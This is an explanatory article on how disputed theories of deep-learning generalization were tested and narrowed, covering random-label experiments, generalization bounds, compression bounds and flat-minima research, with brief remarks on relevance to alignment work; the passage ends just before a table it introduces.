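# How contested deep learning theories were settled, and what alignment research can learn from them

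## What the theories tried to explain, and what it means to settle one

Deep learning is machine learning with artificial neural networks that have many layers. It has produced most of the progress since about 2012 in image recognition, translation and text generation. Engineers made this progress largely by trial and error, without a theory of why the method works so well. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers proposed several such theories, or pieces of them, and some became famous far beyond specialists. The best-known disputes concern random labels, flat minima, the information bottleneck, lottery tickets, double descent and grokking. Later work narrowed most of the original claims and overturned some.

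### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. An image classifier, for example, takes in the brightness of each pixel and returns a score for each possible label, such as "cat" or "truck". To produce those scores, it passes the pixel values through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed curve, called the activation function, to the sum. Without the activation function, extra layers would not let the network compute anything new, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

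Two activation functions come up repeatedly. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, maps every sum to a value between −1 and 1. *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of the open online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, plots both functions and shows that tanh is almost a straight line near zero and almost flat at both ends. A tanh unit therefore gives nearly the same output for inputs of 5 and 50, while a ReLU unit outputs 5 and 50.

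Training means adjusting the weights to lower the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the loss fastest, so the training program steps the other way:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Computing the exact gradient takes a pass through every training example. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from only a small random batch. Dive into Deep Learning's *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent* gives figures for ResNet-50, a standard image network. Training it for 90 passes over the 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, in batches of 256, takes 450,000 updates. The same number of updates with exact gradients would take 5,000 times as much computation.

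A batch gradient is correct on average but noisy at any one step, so with a constant learning rate the weights usually keep jittering around a low point of the loss. For small steps, the amount of jitter depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size. Some theorists later credited this jitter with much of deep learning's success.

Low loss on the training examples is only a means to generalization, which is good performance on data outside the training set. The training error is the average error on the examples used in training. The generalization error is the average error over an endless supply of fresh examples from the same source. Nobody can compute the generalization error, so researchers estimate it by measuring the error on a test set of examples held back from training. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* illustrates the difference between memorizing and generalizing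 with two students who prepare for an exam using past papers. One memorizes every answer. The other has a poor memory but is good at spotting patterns, and scores about 90% on old and new papers alike. The memorizer scores 100% if the exam reuses old questions, but may be unable to answer any new ones.

A model overfits when it matches the training examples more closely than it matches the pattern behind them. Given ten measurements at ten different points, a polynomial of degree nine can pass through all of them, but if the measurements contain errors, the curve will often swing wildly in between. Techniques that counter overfitting are called regularization. One of them, weight decay, shrinks every weight a little at each update. Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay* derives a version that multiplies the weights by (1 − ηλ) before taking the usual step, where η is the learning rate and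 λ sets the strength of the shrinkage.

Another such technique is early stopping, which means halting training once the error on held-out examples stops improving. It helps most when there is label noise, meaning that some training examples are labelled wrongly (a cat as "dog") or that the labels are partly unpredictable. Networks tend to fit the correctly labelled examples first and the mislabelled ones later, so stopping at the right time prevents them from fitting most of the wrong labels.

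### The puzzle

Classical learning theory ties the risk of overfitting to the model's flexibility. If a model can represent only a few functions and one of them fits thousands of examples, the fit is unlikely to be luck. But if a model can fit any labels, a perfect fit is no evidence that it has found a pattern. The traditional advice was therefore to use far fewer parameters than examples, or to regularize heavily.

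ResNet-50 has about 25 million adjustable weights, roughly twenty for every photograph in ImageNet. Researchers call a network with more weights than training examples overparameterized. By the classical reasoning, such a network should memorize the training set and fail on new examples, but according to a magazine article in Communications of the ACM, these networks "generalize to new data quite well". In a 2016 experiment, ordinary image networks fitted even randomly assigned labels, which ruled out the explanation that they were too rigid to memorize.

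Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* reports two further observations that count against the classical picture. Among networks that fit the training set perfectly, a larger one often has lower test error. Weight decay at its usual strength also does not stop a network from fitting the training set exactly, so if it helps, it must do so for a different reason than the one textbooks used to give.

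A model can memorize its training data and still generalize. The nearest-neighbour rule, for example, stores the whole training set and gives each new input the label of the most similar stored example. Its training error is zero, yet under mild conditions it generalizes, provided its measure of similarity suits the data. Researchers still lacked an explanation of how neural networks do both.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, thinks that people overrated the puzzle from the start. His running example is a high-degree polynomial whose loss includes a penalty of γ^j × w² for the coefficient w of the j-th power of x. Because γ is greater than 1, the penalty is heavier for higher powers. The model can represent very wiggly curves, but it uses the high powers only where the low ones fit poorly. Wilson compared a penalized polynomial of degree 15 with ordinary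 ones of degree 2 and degree 15, on three problems of differing complexity and with varying amounts of data. The penalized one did at least as well as the others throughout. He calls such a preference for simple solutions, which rules nothing out, a soft inductive bias. He also argues that decades-old mathematics already covers such models, because its results depend on how far the trained model can be compressed, not on everything the model could have represented.

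This seems to correctly explain how a very flexible model can generalize at all, but it explains less about where a neural network gets its preference for simple solutions. Someone deliberately added the polynomial's penalty, whereas a network's preference might come from its architecture (the arrangement of the layers), from SGD, or from the number of weights, which Wilson himself lists as one possible source. Much of the dispute since 2016 has been about which it is.

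This form of the puzzle applies mainly to classifiers trained on the same examples many times. Large language models usually go through their enormous training text about once and, as Dive into Deep Learning notes, never come close to fitting it exactly. A theory built for the image networks of 2017 may not apply to them.

### What makes a theory mechanistic

A mechanistic theory is an account of which internal process in a network or its training produces a behaviour. One example is the theory that the noise in SGD pushes the weights towards solutions that generalize. Such a theory might explain a regularity, such as the fact that larger networks usually have lower test error. A mathematical guarantee about test error is a third kind of claim. *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?*, a researcher's blog essay from about 2022, points out that the validity of such a guarantee depends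 on its proof and that no experiment can refute it.

A complete record of the arithmetic is not enough either. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) observe in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that anyone with the weights and the data can calculate every activation and every update exactly. These calculations describe what happened perfectly but teach almost nothing that applies to the next network. A mechanistic theory leaves out nearly all of this detail and attributes the behaviour to one process. Researchers can test the theory by changing that process while holding everything else fixed. If the theory is right, the behaviour should change too.

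Such tests are easy to set up compared with those in most sciences. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists the ingredients of a training run as the architecture, the data, the loss and the update rule, all of which can be observed directly. An experimenter can record every weight at every step and rerun the training with one ingredient changed. But the ingredients interact in complicated ways, so changing one tends to disturb several others.

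Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and to find ways to check that they do. Their work depends on mechanistic theories because different internal processes can produce the same good behaviour in tests, and only knowledge of the process gives grounds for predicting what a system will do in untested situations.

### Four claims in one theory

A home baker makes four claims if she reports that her dough rises faster on a sunny windowsill because light stimulates the yeast, and tells her friends to put theirs there too.

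The existence claim is that the effect occurs. Dough on the sill does rise faster than dough on the counter, as anyone can confirm by timing it. The scope claim is that the effect occurs widely, but friends who try it in July, when the whole kitchen is warm, see no difference. The cause claim is that light is the reason. A sceptical neighbour tests this by putting one bowl on the sill under a thick dark cloth and another in a cold corner under a bright lamp that gives off no heat. The covered dough rises quickly and the lit dough does not, so the reason is warmth. The use claim is that knowing all this helps people bake, which is only partly true. The windowsill advice works in January, although the reason given for it is wrong, but a friend who buys a lamp because she believes that reason wastes her money.

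Theories about neural networks can be divided into the same kinds of claim, and each kind needs its own evidence. A careful replication is enough to show that an effect exists. Testing its scope requires runs on other data, architectures and training settings, and Jeffares and van der Schaar want researchers to give scope far more attention. They see little evidence that several of the most famous effects of the period appear in practical applications.

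Cause is the hardest to establish, because so many quantities change together during training. Jeffares and van der Schaar used a deliberately absurd theory to show how little a good fit proves. They rounded the weights of some networks, counted how many came out as prime numbers, and found that the count tracked test performance in examples of both double descent and grokking, though nobody thinks that prime numbers help a network generalize. More plausible explanations have had a similar problem. *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?* says that researchers know many properties that correlate with generalization, but that none of them is a cause, because they "all break under some experimental condition."

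Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that two equally accurate explanations can differ in value because one of them gives people something to apply elsewhere. They count benefits to society as well as technical ones. Including both matters for alignment, because people there often want a reason to trust or distrust a system, and having one may not raise accuracy on any test set.

### When a dispute counts as settled

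A dispute over such a theory counts as settled once independent groups agree on when the effect appears and researchers have tested the rival causes against each other.

Independence matters because an effect can depend on choices that a single laboratory makes without much thought, such as the size of the initial weights or when to stop training. Testing the rival theories matters because nearly all of them fit the original observation they were designed to explain. To tell them apart, someone has to find a condition under which they predict different results. Jeffares and van der Schaar complain that researchers make little effort to compare competing theories in this way. Under this standard, a dispute can be settled without unanimity or a winning theory. It can end with everyone agreeing that the proposed cause failed and that nobody has a better one.

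By this standard, the large question of why deep networks generalize is still open. *Dive into Deep Learning* calls it "for the most part a massive open question". Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, tie the test error of each trained network to the features it has learned, and report guarantees orders of magnitude tighter than those of earlier approaches. *Neural Expansion* (2026) offers what its title calls a unified mechanism. *Deep lifts* (2026) argues that networks can generalize "even with the dumbest optimizer". If that holds for the networks people use in practice, it counts against any theory that attributes generalization entirely to SGD. Simon and colleagues think that a real theory is emerging, and they expect it to make quantitative predictions that experiments could prove wrong. The new proposals have yet to be tested against one another,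 so for now each mainly adds another candidate explanation.

Narrower disputes are easier to settle, partly because a theory's claims can get different verdicts. A theory can be right about an effect and wrong about its cause. For example, a baker may be right that dough rises faster on a winter windowsill but wrong that light is the reason. So hearing that a famous theory has been "debunked" is not very informative until we know which claim failed. People sometimes discard a real effect along with its bad explanation. They also treat a successful replication as confirming the original explanation, even though the replication fits every rival explanation of the effect equally well.

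## Random labels and the failure of classical generalization bounds

The classical way to explain why a trained model works on new data is to prove a generalization bound. This is an inequality that holds with high probability over the random choice of training examples:

error on new data ≤ error on training data + complexity term

The complexity term grows with the flexibility of the model and shrinks as the number of examples, n, grows. For a class of N possible functions, one textbook version of the term is √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n), where δ is the accepted risk that the training sample is misleading. With 50,000 examples, a δ of 5% and 1,000 functions, the term is 0.01, so the error on new data is at most one percentage point above the training error. For a class so large that singling out one function takes a million bits, the term is 2.6. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound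 gives no information, and theorists call it vacuous.

In theory, a network's weights vary continuously, so theorists usually replace ln N with another measure of flexibility. The VC dimension is the largest number of points to which the class can give every possible combination of two labels. Straight lines in a plane can split three points in all eight ways but cannot split any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is three. A VC bound is useful only when the VC dimension is much smaller than n.

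Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit random labels. A coin toss labels each training input +1 or −1, and the function in the class that best matches these labels gets a score from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (a perfect match). The Rademacher complexity is the average score over many rounds of tosses. The bound adds twice this number to the training error, so it is vacuous for a class that can fit any labeling.

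Both measures lead to uniform convergence bounds, which guarantee that training and test error are close for every function in a class at once, so a theorist does not need to know which function training will pick.

### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) ran something close to the coin-flip test on real networks in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, replaced every label with a random one, and trained standard image networks with the usual settings. The table gives their results with regularization turned off. Every network reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels.

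| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

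The networks did no better on the test set than guessing, which gives 10%, so they had memorized the random labels and learned nothing that carried over. Memorizing took only a small constant factor longer than ordinary training. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a full-sized Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels without being tuned for the task.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the photographs with random pixels. The networks fitted those too, and began to do so sooner than with random labels, perhaps because random images differ from each other more than photographs of the same kind of object do. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. The networks were evidently learning the pattern that remained in the data while memorizing the random labels.

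Regularization mattered less than textbooks suggested. Random cropping of the images and weight decay together raised the small Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. On ImageNet the gain was much larger, from 59.80% with no regularization to 77.84% with all of it, but even 59.80% is about 600 times better than guessing. Regularization did not reliably prevent memorization either. With weight decay and dropout (which switches off random units during training), Inception still fitted 91% of the random ImageNet labels. With weight decay, however, the small AlexNet failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10.

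The paper also proves that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labeling of n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000 weights, about a sixteenth as many as the small Inception network has.

### What the experiment ruled out

The two training runs differed only in their labels, so no quantity that ignores the labels can explain why one reached 86% test accuracy and the other 10%. This rules out the VC dimension and the Rademacher complexity of the whole hypothesis class. It also rules out uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the trained model in the worst case.

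The random-label result does not rule out explanations that depend on the data or on the weights that training found. For example, SGD might find a simple function whenever one fits the data, and a complicated one only when no simple one fits. Zhang and colleagues explored this idea with linear models, where SGD started from zero finds the exact fit with the smallest weights (measured by the sum of their squares). They found that small weights did not reliably predict low test error. On MNIST digits, a preprocessing step raised the size of the solution from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error.

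In terms of the four claims, the paper established an existence claim and refuted several proposed causes, but did not propose a new one.

### Real patterns first, noise later

Within months, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, accepted that networks can memorize random labels but argued that they do not necessarily memorize in ordinary training, where the data contain patterns. They looked for differences between the two cases.

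"A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks" trained a network 100 times from different starting weights, each time for a single pass over the data, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the network got some examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. With random inputs, all the examples were about equally hard, as one would expect if the network has to store each one separately.

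They then mixed real and random labels. Accuracy on held-out data peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. The network's decision boundaries also became more complicated during that stage, so that a tiny change in the pixels could change the predicted class of more and more images. Dropout slowed memorization of random labels considerably but did little harm to learning on real ones.

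A later survey, *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), judges the evidence for this order of learning sufficient and gives a plausible reason for it. Examples that share a pattern push the weights in the same direction, so their gradients add up, while the gradients from randomly labelled examples largely cancel. This explains the order of learning better than it explains why the resulting function works on new photographs, which Arpit and colleagues said remained unclear. They suggested abandoning measures of capacity that ignore the dataset.

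### Bounds that grow with more data

Theorists were already moving in that direction. In 2017 and 2018, groups led by Peter Bartlett and Behnam Neyshabur published bounds that depend on the trained weights. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the Neyshabur group's complexity term is

(B × d × √h) / (γ × √n) × (product of the layers' spectral norms) × (distance the weights moved)

Here B is the largest size of an input, d the number of layers and h the number of units per layer. The margin γ is the correct label's score minus the next-highest score. The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch an input, and the bound measures the distance moved relative to these norms. A network that memorizes random labels should need larger weights or have smaller margins than one trained on true labels, so a bound like this can at least differ between the two cases.

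Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested whether these bounds fall as the training set size n grows. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, one example at a time, until 99% of the training digits had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell in proportion to n^−0.43. But the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n, which more than cancels the √n in the bounds' denominator. As a result, the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Doubling the data therefore cut the test error by about a quarter but raised the bounds by at least 60%.

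These bounds rose when the generalization error they were meant to explain fell, which is a worse failure than being too large. A bound that is only too large might still follow the same trend as the error, and someone might tighten it later. The result depends on the settings, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that uniform convergence itself was at fault, and they built an example in which it provably fails. The model is a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the input and predicts +1 or −1 according to the sign. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which reveal the label, and D noise coordinates, which are unrelated to it. The classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step, which adds each training input, multiplied by its label, to the weights. The signal weights all build up in the right direction,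 while the noise weights sum the noise in the training examples and so effectively record the training set.

Suppose there are 100 training examples and 1,000,000 noise coordinates, each with variance 1/1,000,000, so that the noise in each example has a length of about 1. The classifier's weights contain a copy of each training example's noise. When the classifier scores a training example, the copy of that example's noise contributes about 1. The other 99 copies are nearly perpendicular to the example's noise and contribute about 0.001 each, with random signs, or about 0.01 altogether. A fresh example has no copy in the weights, so its noise contributes only about 0.01. If the sign of a training example's noise is reversed while its signal and label stay the same, the noise contributes about −1. In the proportions that Nagarajan and Kolter chose, the signal contributes 0.125 in every case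 (their figures are all 32 times larger, which changes no prediction).

| Input | Signal | Noise | Total (positive means correct) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training example | 0.125 | about 1 | about 1.125 |
| Fresh example | 0.125 | about ±0.01 | about 0.125 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 0.125 | about −1 | about −0.875 |

The classifier is therefore right on practically all new data but wrong on every example in the reversed copy of its training set. Because the noise is symmetric around zero, the reversed set and the original are equally likely to occur as training sets.

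This makes any uniform convergence bound nearly vacuous. Such a bound may ignore a small share of unlucky training sets, say a quarter of them, but it has to ignore the same ones for every classifier. Whichever quarter is left out, at least half of all training sets remain along with their reversed copies. For nearly all of those, the classifier trained on the original set has a test error near 0 but an error of 100% on the reversed copy, so the bound must be almost 1 or larger. The theorem holds even when the class is shrunk to only the classifiers this training procedure produces, all of which generalize well.

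Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell steadily as the training set grew to about 65,000 points. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label to match, the network misclassified all of them. Its boundary between the classes was roughly in the right place overall but bulged around each training point.

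They conjectured but did not prove that large networks in general are simple on a coarse scale and complicated on a fine one. Their theorem leaves open whether uniform convergence might work for networks trained with weight decay. It also covers only two-sided bounds on the gap, although they showed that the usual PAC-Bayes bounds, which look one-sided, have the same problem in this example.

### The compression defence

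Wilson, whose penalized polynomial appeared in the previous section, thinks theorists drew the wrong lesson from random labels. He writes that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did." Part of his argument is that the random-label results are not special to neural networks. A Gaussian process, a much older kind of model, can also fit CIFAR-10 with partly random labels exactly and still predict reasonably well, though its predictions get gradually worse as the share of random labels grows.

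He also argues, as mentioned earlier, that decades-old bounds based on compression already cover such models. In the formula at the start of this section, ln N treats all functions in the class alike. Suppose instead that, before seeing the data, a theorist gives each function h a weight P(h), where the weights add up to 1 and functions with shorter descriptions get larger weights. The same proof then works with ln(1/P(h)) in place of ln N, so the bound no longer depends on the size of the class. For a trained network, ln(1/P(h)) is roughly 0.69 times the number of bits in its compressed file. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from a single function to a probability distribution over functions.

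Random labels pose no problem for a bound of this kind. A list of 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 21 kilobytes, and nobody can compress it further, so a network that reproduces the list needs a file of about that size or more. Putting 21 kilobytes into the formula gives 1.07, which is vacuous, as it should be. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) confirmed this in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, where all their bounds came out at 100% with shuffled labels.

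It is less clear how much the bounds explain on real labels. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy published the first non-vacuous bound for a deep network in 2017, guaranteeing an error below 16.1% on a two-class version of MNIST. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) extended such bounds to ImageNet but described them as "far from tight". Lotfi and colleagues improved on these by training networks in a small random subspace of the weights and rounding the result to a few values, which compressed one MNIST classifier to 0.38 kilobytes. Their bounds guaranteed an error of at most 11.6% on MNIST, 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and 93.5% on ImageNet. The last two are better than guessing, which gives errors of 90% on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% on ImageNet, but they are far above the actual errors of the networks in the 2016 experiments, which were about 11% on CIFAR-10 and 22% on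 ImageNet.

Wilson cites a much better figure for CIFAR-10, 16.6%, from the same paper, which he co-authored. To get it, Lotfi and colleagues first trained a network on part of the data, then counted only the bits needed to describe how it changed afterwards. Most of the learning happens in the first stage, which the bound does not cover. Lotfi and colleagues write that a bound that relies on this kind of earlier training "is no explanation for generalization at all". The 58.2% figure is therefore the one to use for explaining generalization.

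Shuofeng Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, raise a different objection to these compression bounds. They split the bounds into their two terms and varied the amount of training data. The complexity term barely changed, and it was about as flat for MNIST as for CIFAR-10. The other term, the training error of the compressed network, tracked the test error. This term is large because compression damages the network. In their view, the bound mostly measures the quality of the compression.

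Zhang and Louis had more success with a PAC-Bayes bound that uses the probability that random weights fit the training set. The bound ranks CIFAR-10, MNIST and a set of clothing images in the right order of difficulty, and it rises smoothly as labels become more random. But they have to estimate the probability with a Gaussian process, so the bound cannot reflect the features that a network learns or the choice of optimizer.

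The two sides differ over whether a bound on a compressed network explains why the original generalizes, as Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example shows. Setting the million noise weights to zero leaves a tiny, accurate classifier that is easy to bound. The original classifier is just as accurate, but its noise weights record random numbers that nobody can compress, and in this example no uniform convergence bound for the small classifier can extend to the original. A compression bound therefore explains why some simplified version of a network generalizes. Wilson replies that compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that newer bounds for language models with billions of weights do not need this kind of compression. For the image networks in the original dispute, there is still no argument that extends the bound from the compressed network to the one people use.

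Wilson seems right that the random-label result never contradicted learning theory as a whole, and that a preference for compressible functions can explain how a network can both memorize and generalize. He also grants that researchers are only beginning to understand why this preference is stronger in larger networks. So the claim about the cause is still open, though it is narrower than it was in 2016.

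### Did one paper kill a field?

In 2026 the blogger LawrenceC wrote on LessWrong that the random-label paper had arguably killed classical deep learning theory and that Nagarajan and Kolter had finished the job, while granting that no single paper really kills a field. Within days LawrenceC published a partial retraction, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, mainly of a sceptical review of the paper by Simon and colleagues on an emerging theory of deep learning.

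A closer look at theories of extremely wide networks changed LawrenceC's mind. In the best-known version, each weight moves so little during training that the network never learns new features and behaves like a linear model, unlike real networks. Mean-field theory scales the weights differently, which allows features to change. Greg Yang's Tensor Programs built on related work and led to a method that lets engineers tune settings such as the learning rate on a small network and reuse them on a much wider one. LawrenceC considers this perhaps the only clear practical success of modern deep learning theory, but adds that none of this work addresses the puzzles that the 2016 and 2019 papers raised, and still calls their results "genuinely damning" for the older uniform-convergence and PAC-Bayes approaches.

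That conclusion holds for spectral-norm bounds but is too broad for PAC-Bayes bounds, some of which distinguish real labels from random ones and give non-vacuous guarantees.

The case against generalization bounds also seems to have built up gradually. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) traces the puzzle back to work from 1996 and 2014, and credits the random-label paper with sharpening it and setting off a large research effort. Many of the bounds that Nagarajan and Kolter criticized came out of that effort. The 2016 experiment almost immediately ruled out explanations based only on what a network could represent, because the test was easy to run and the result was unambiguous. But nobody showed until 2019 that the best-known replacement bounds increased with the size of the training set when they should have decreased, although this only required training the same small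 network on training sets of different sizes and plotting the bound next to the test error.

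## Flat minima and the large tests of generalization measures

If networks prefer simple solutions, the noise in SGD might be the reason. According to the theory of flat minima, this noise steers training towards flat minima, and flatness makes the network generalize. A minimum is a setting of the weights that no small change can improve. The loss changes little when the weights move a short way from a flat minimum, but climbs steeply when they move the same distance from a sharp one.

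Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued for flat minima in 1997. They relied on the link between compression and generalization from the previous section, which Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp had applied to networks in 1993. A weight that works equally well anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 needs only one decimal place, while a weight that works only between 0.51233 and 0.51235 needs five. A network at a flat minimum therefore has a shorter description and should generalize better. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) points out that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber did not think flatness alone was enough and also wanted the minimum to be equally flat for every weight.

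### Small and large batches

The theory became prominent in deep learning as an explanation for a practical problem. Engineers wanted to train with large batches, because many processors can share the work, but the resulting networks did worse on test data. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) attributed this to sharp minima. They argued that the noise of small batches pushes the weights out of sharp minima until they settle in a flat one, and that large batches are not noisy enough to do this.

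Keskar and colleagues trained each of six networks five times with batches of 256 examples and five times with batches containing a tenth of the training set. They continued training until the loss stopped improving. To measure sharpness, they searched a tiny box around the final weights for the largest rise in the loss, and expressed that rise as a percentage of one plus the loss at the final weights.

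| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected, MNIST digits | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT speech | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 311 |
| AlexNet type, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.6 | 707 |
| VGG type, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
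| AlexNet type, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.9 | 259 |
| VGG type, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.8 | 422 |

Both methods fitted the training data almost perfectly, so training fit did not explain the gap. Ordinary overfitting did not explain it either, because test accuracy did not peak and then fall during training.

In another experiment, Keskar and colleagues saved a network after each of 100 small-batch passes over the data and continued training from each saved copy with large batches. Copies from the first few passes ended at sharp minima with poor test accuracy. Later copies ended at flatter minima with better test accuracy, apparently because small-batch training had already reached a flat region.

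These results show that sharpness and test error were correlated, but not that one caused the other. One result in the paper's appendix counts against a causal link. When Keskar and colleagues added flipped, rotated and shifted copies of the training images, the large-batch VGG network reached 90.26% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 89.82% for small batches. Its sharpness was still 469, so it had caught up without finding a flat minimum.

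Another, simpler explanation for the gap was that larger batches mean fewer updates for the same number of passes over the data. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017), which appeared eight months later, proposed training longer. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, reports that adjusting the number of updates can remove the gap, and that engineers have trained on ImageNet with batches of 8,192 without losing accuracy.

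### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues raised a more basic problem in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017). If the input to a ReLU unit becomes ten times larger, so does its output. You can therefore multiply all the weights leading into a unit by 10 and divide all the weights leading out of it by 10 without changing the function the network computes.

The smallest example has one hidden unit, with weight w₁ leading in and w₂ leading out. Suppose the only training example has input 1 and target 1. For positive weights, the squared error is

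loss = (w₁ × w₂ − 1)²

The second derivative measures how strongly the loss curves as one weight changes. It is 2w₂² for w₁ and 2w₁² for w₂. At (1, 1) the loss is zero and the two second derivatives add up to 2 + 2 = 4. The loss is also zero at (10, 0.1), where they add up to 0.02 + 200, or about 200, and at (100, 0.01), where they add up to about 20,000. By this measure the second minimum is 50 times sharper than the first, but all three networks have the same test error because they give the same output for every input.

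Dinh and colleagues proved that the same trick works on ReLU networks in general, and that it also defeats Keskar's measure when the search covers all the weights. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had defined flatness by the size of the region in which the error stays roughly constant. That definition fails for a different reason, which is that the region has infinite volume around every minimum, so all minima are equally flat. The only measure Dinh and colleagues could not defeat was a version of Keskar's that searches just a few random directions, and large-batch networks had come out sharper on that version too.

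Dinh and colleagues in effect ran an experiment on the proposed cause. They rescaled networks by hand, changing their flatness but not the functions they computed, so generalization stayed exactly the same. Flatness in this sense therefore cannot be what makes a network generalize. But ordinary training may rarely produce such lopsided weights, and among the networks it does produce, flatness could still be correlated with something that affects generalization.

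Defenders of the theory replied by changing the definition of flatness. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) was an early attempt. The best-known version, adaptive sharpness, moves each weight in proportion to its size. In the example, this multiplies each second derivative by the square of its weight. At (1, 1) the total is 1 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 4, and at (10, 0.1) it is 100 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 200 = 4. This answers the rescaling objection, but experiments are needed to show whether the new measure predicts test error.

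### From single demonstrations to thousands of networks

By 2019 researchers had proposed dozens of measures meant to predict generalization, usually testing them on a handful of networks. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) compared 40 of them on more than 10,000 networks. They chose three values for each of seven settings, such as batch size, learning rate and depth, and trained a small image network with each of the 2,187 combinations. They stopped every run at about the same training loss, because differences in loss would otherwise have predicted much of the difference in generalization.

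They scored each measure by rank correlation, which is 1 if the measure puts every pair of networks in the right order, −1 if it gets every pair wrong, and 0 if it does no better than chance. A version of sharpness that accounts for the size of the weights did best, scoring 0.484, which means it ordered about 74% of pairs correctly. The number of weights scored −0.175. The spectral-norm generalization bound from the previous section scored −0.537, so networks with a worse guarantee tended to generalize better.

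A setting such as the learning rate might affect both sharpness and test error, making them correlate even if neither influenced the other. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compared networks that differed in only one setting. Sharpness still correlated strongly with test error when that setting was depth (0.824) or learning rate (0.762), but only weakly when it was dropout (0.148). This was the best evidence so far that flatness matters, though it came only from small convolutional networks trained on two image datasets.

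Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to the use of averages. If sharpness causes poor generalization, it should not predict the effect of one change correctly and the effect of another backwards. They made 1.6 million comparisons with 24 measures. In each test, they trained two configurations that differed in one setting, each from ten random starts, and checked whether a measure predicted which would generalize better. Every measure gave the wrong answer every time in at least one test. One flatness measure did well when networks grew from three layers to four but failed completely when they grew from four to five.

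Under a worst-case standard, a single odd configuration can disqualify a measure that is usually right. But when depth changed, many measures failed in most of the tests. Dziugaite and colleagues also found that changes in width, which had been part of the earlier study, mostly had too little effect on test error to test the measures. Only 328 of 4,000 such tests showed a difference larger than random variation.

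Zhang and Louis later found that small changes in training can greatly change a measure without affecting the network's performance much. The path norm, which sums the products of weights along every route through a network, had been one of the better measures in the 2019 study. When Zhang and Louis cut one optimizer's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001, the path norm jumped from around 0.1 to more than 100,000, while test error barely changed. A flatness measure based on PAC-Bayes theory was steadier, but it gave nearly the same values for MNIST and CIFAR-10, although CIFAR-10 is much harder.

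In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) extended the test to larger and newer networks, including transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. They used adaptive sharpness, so the rescaling objection did not apply. A positive correlation in the table means that flatter networks had lower test error.

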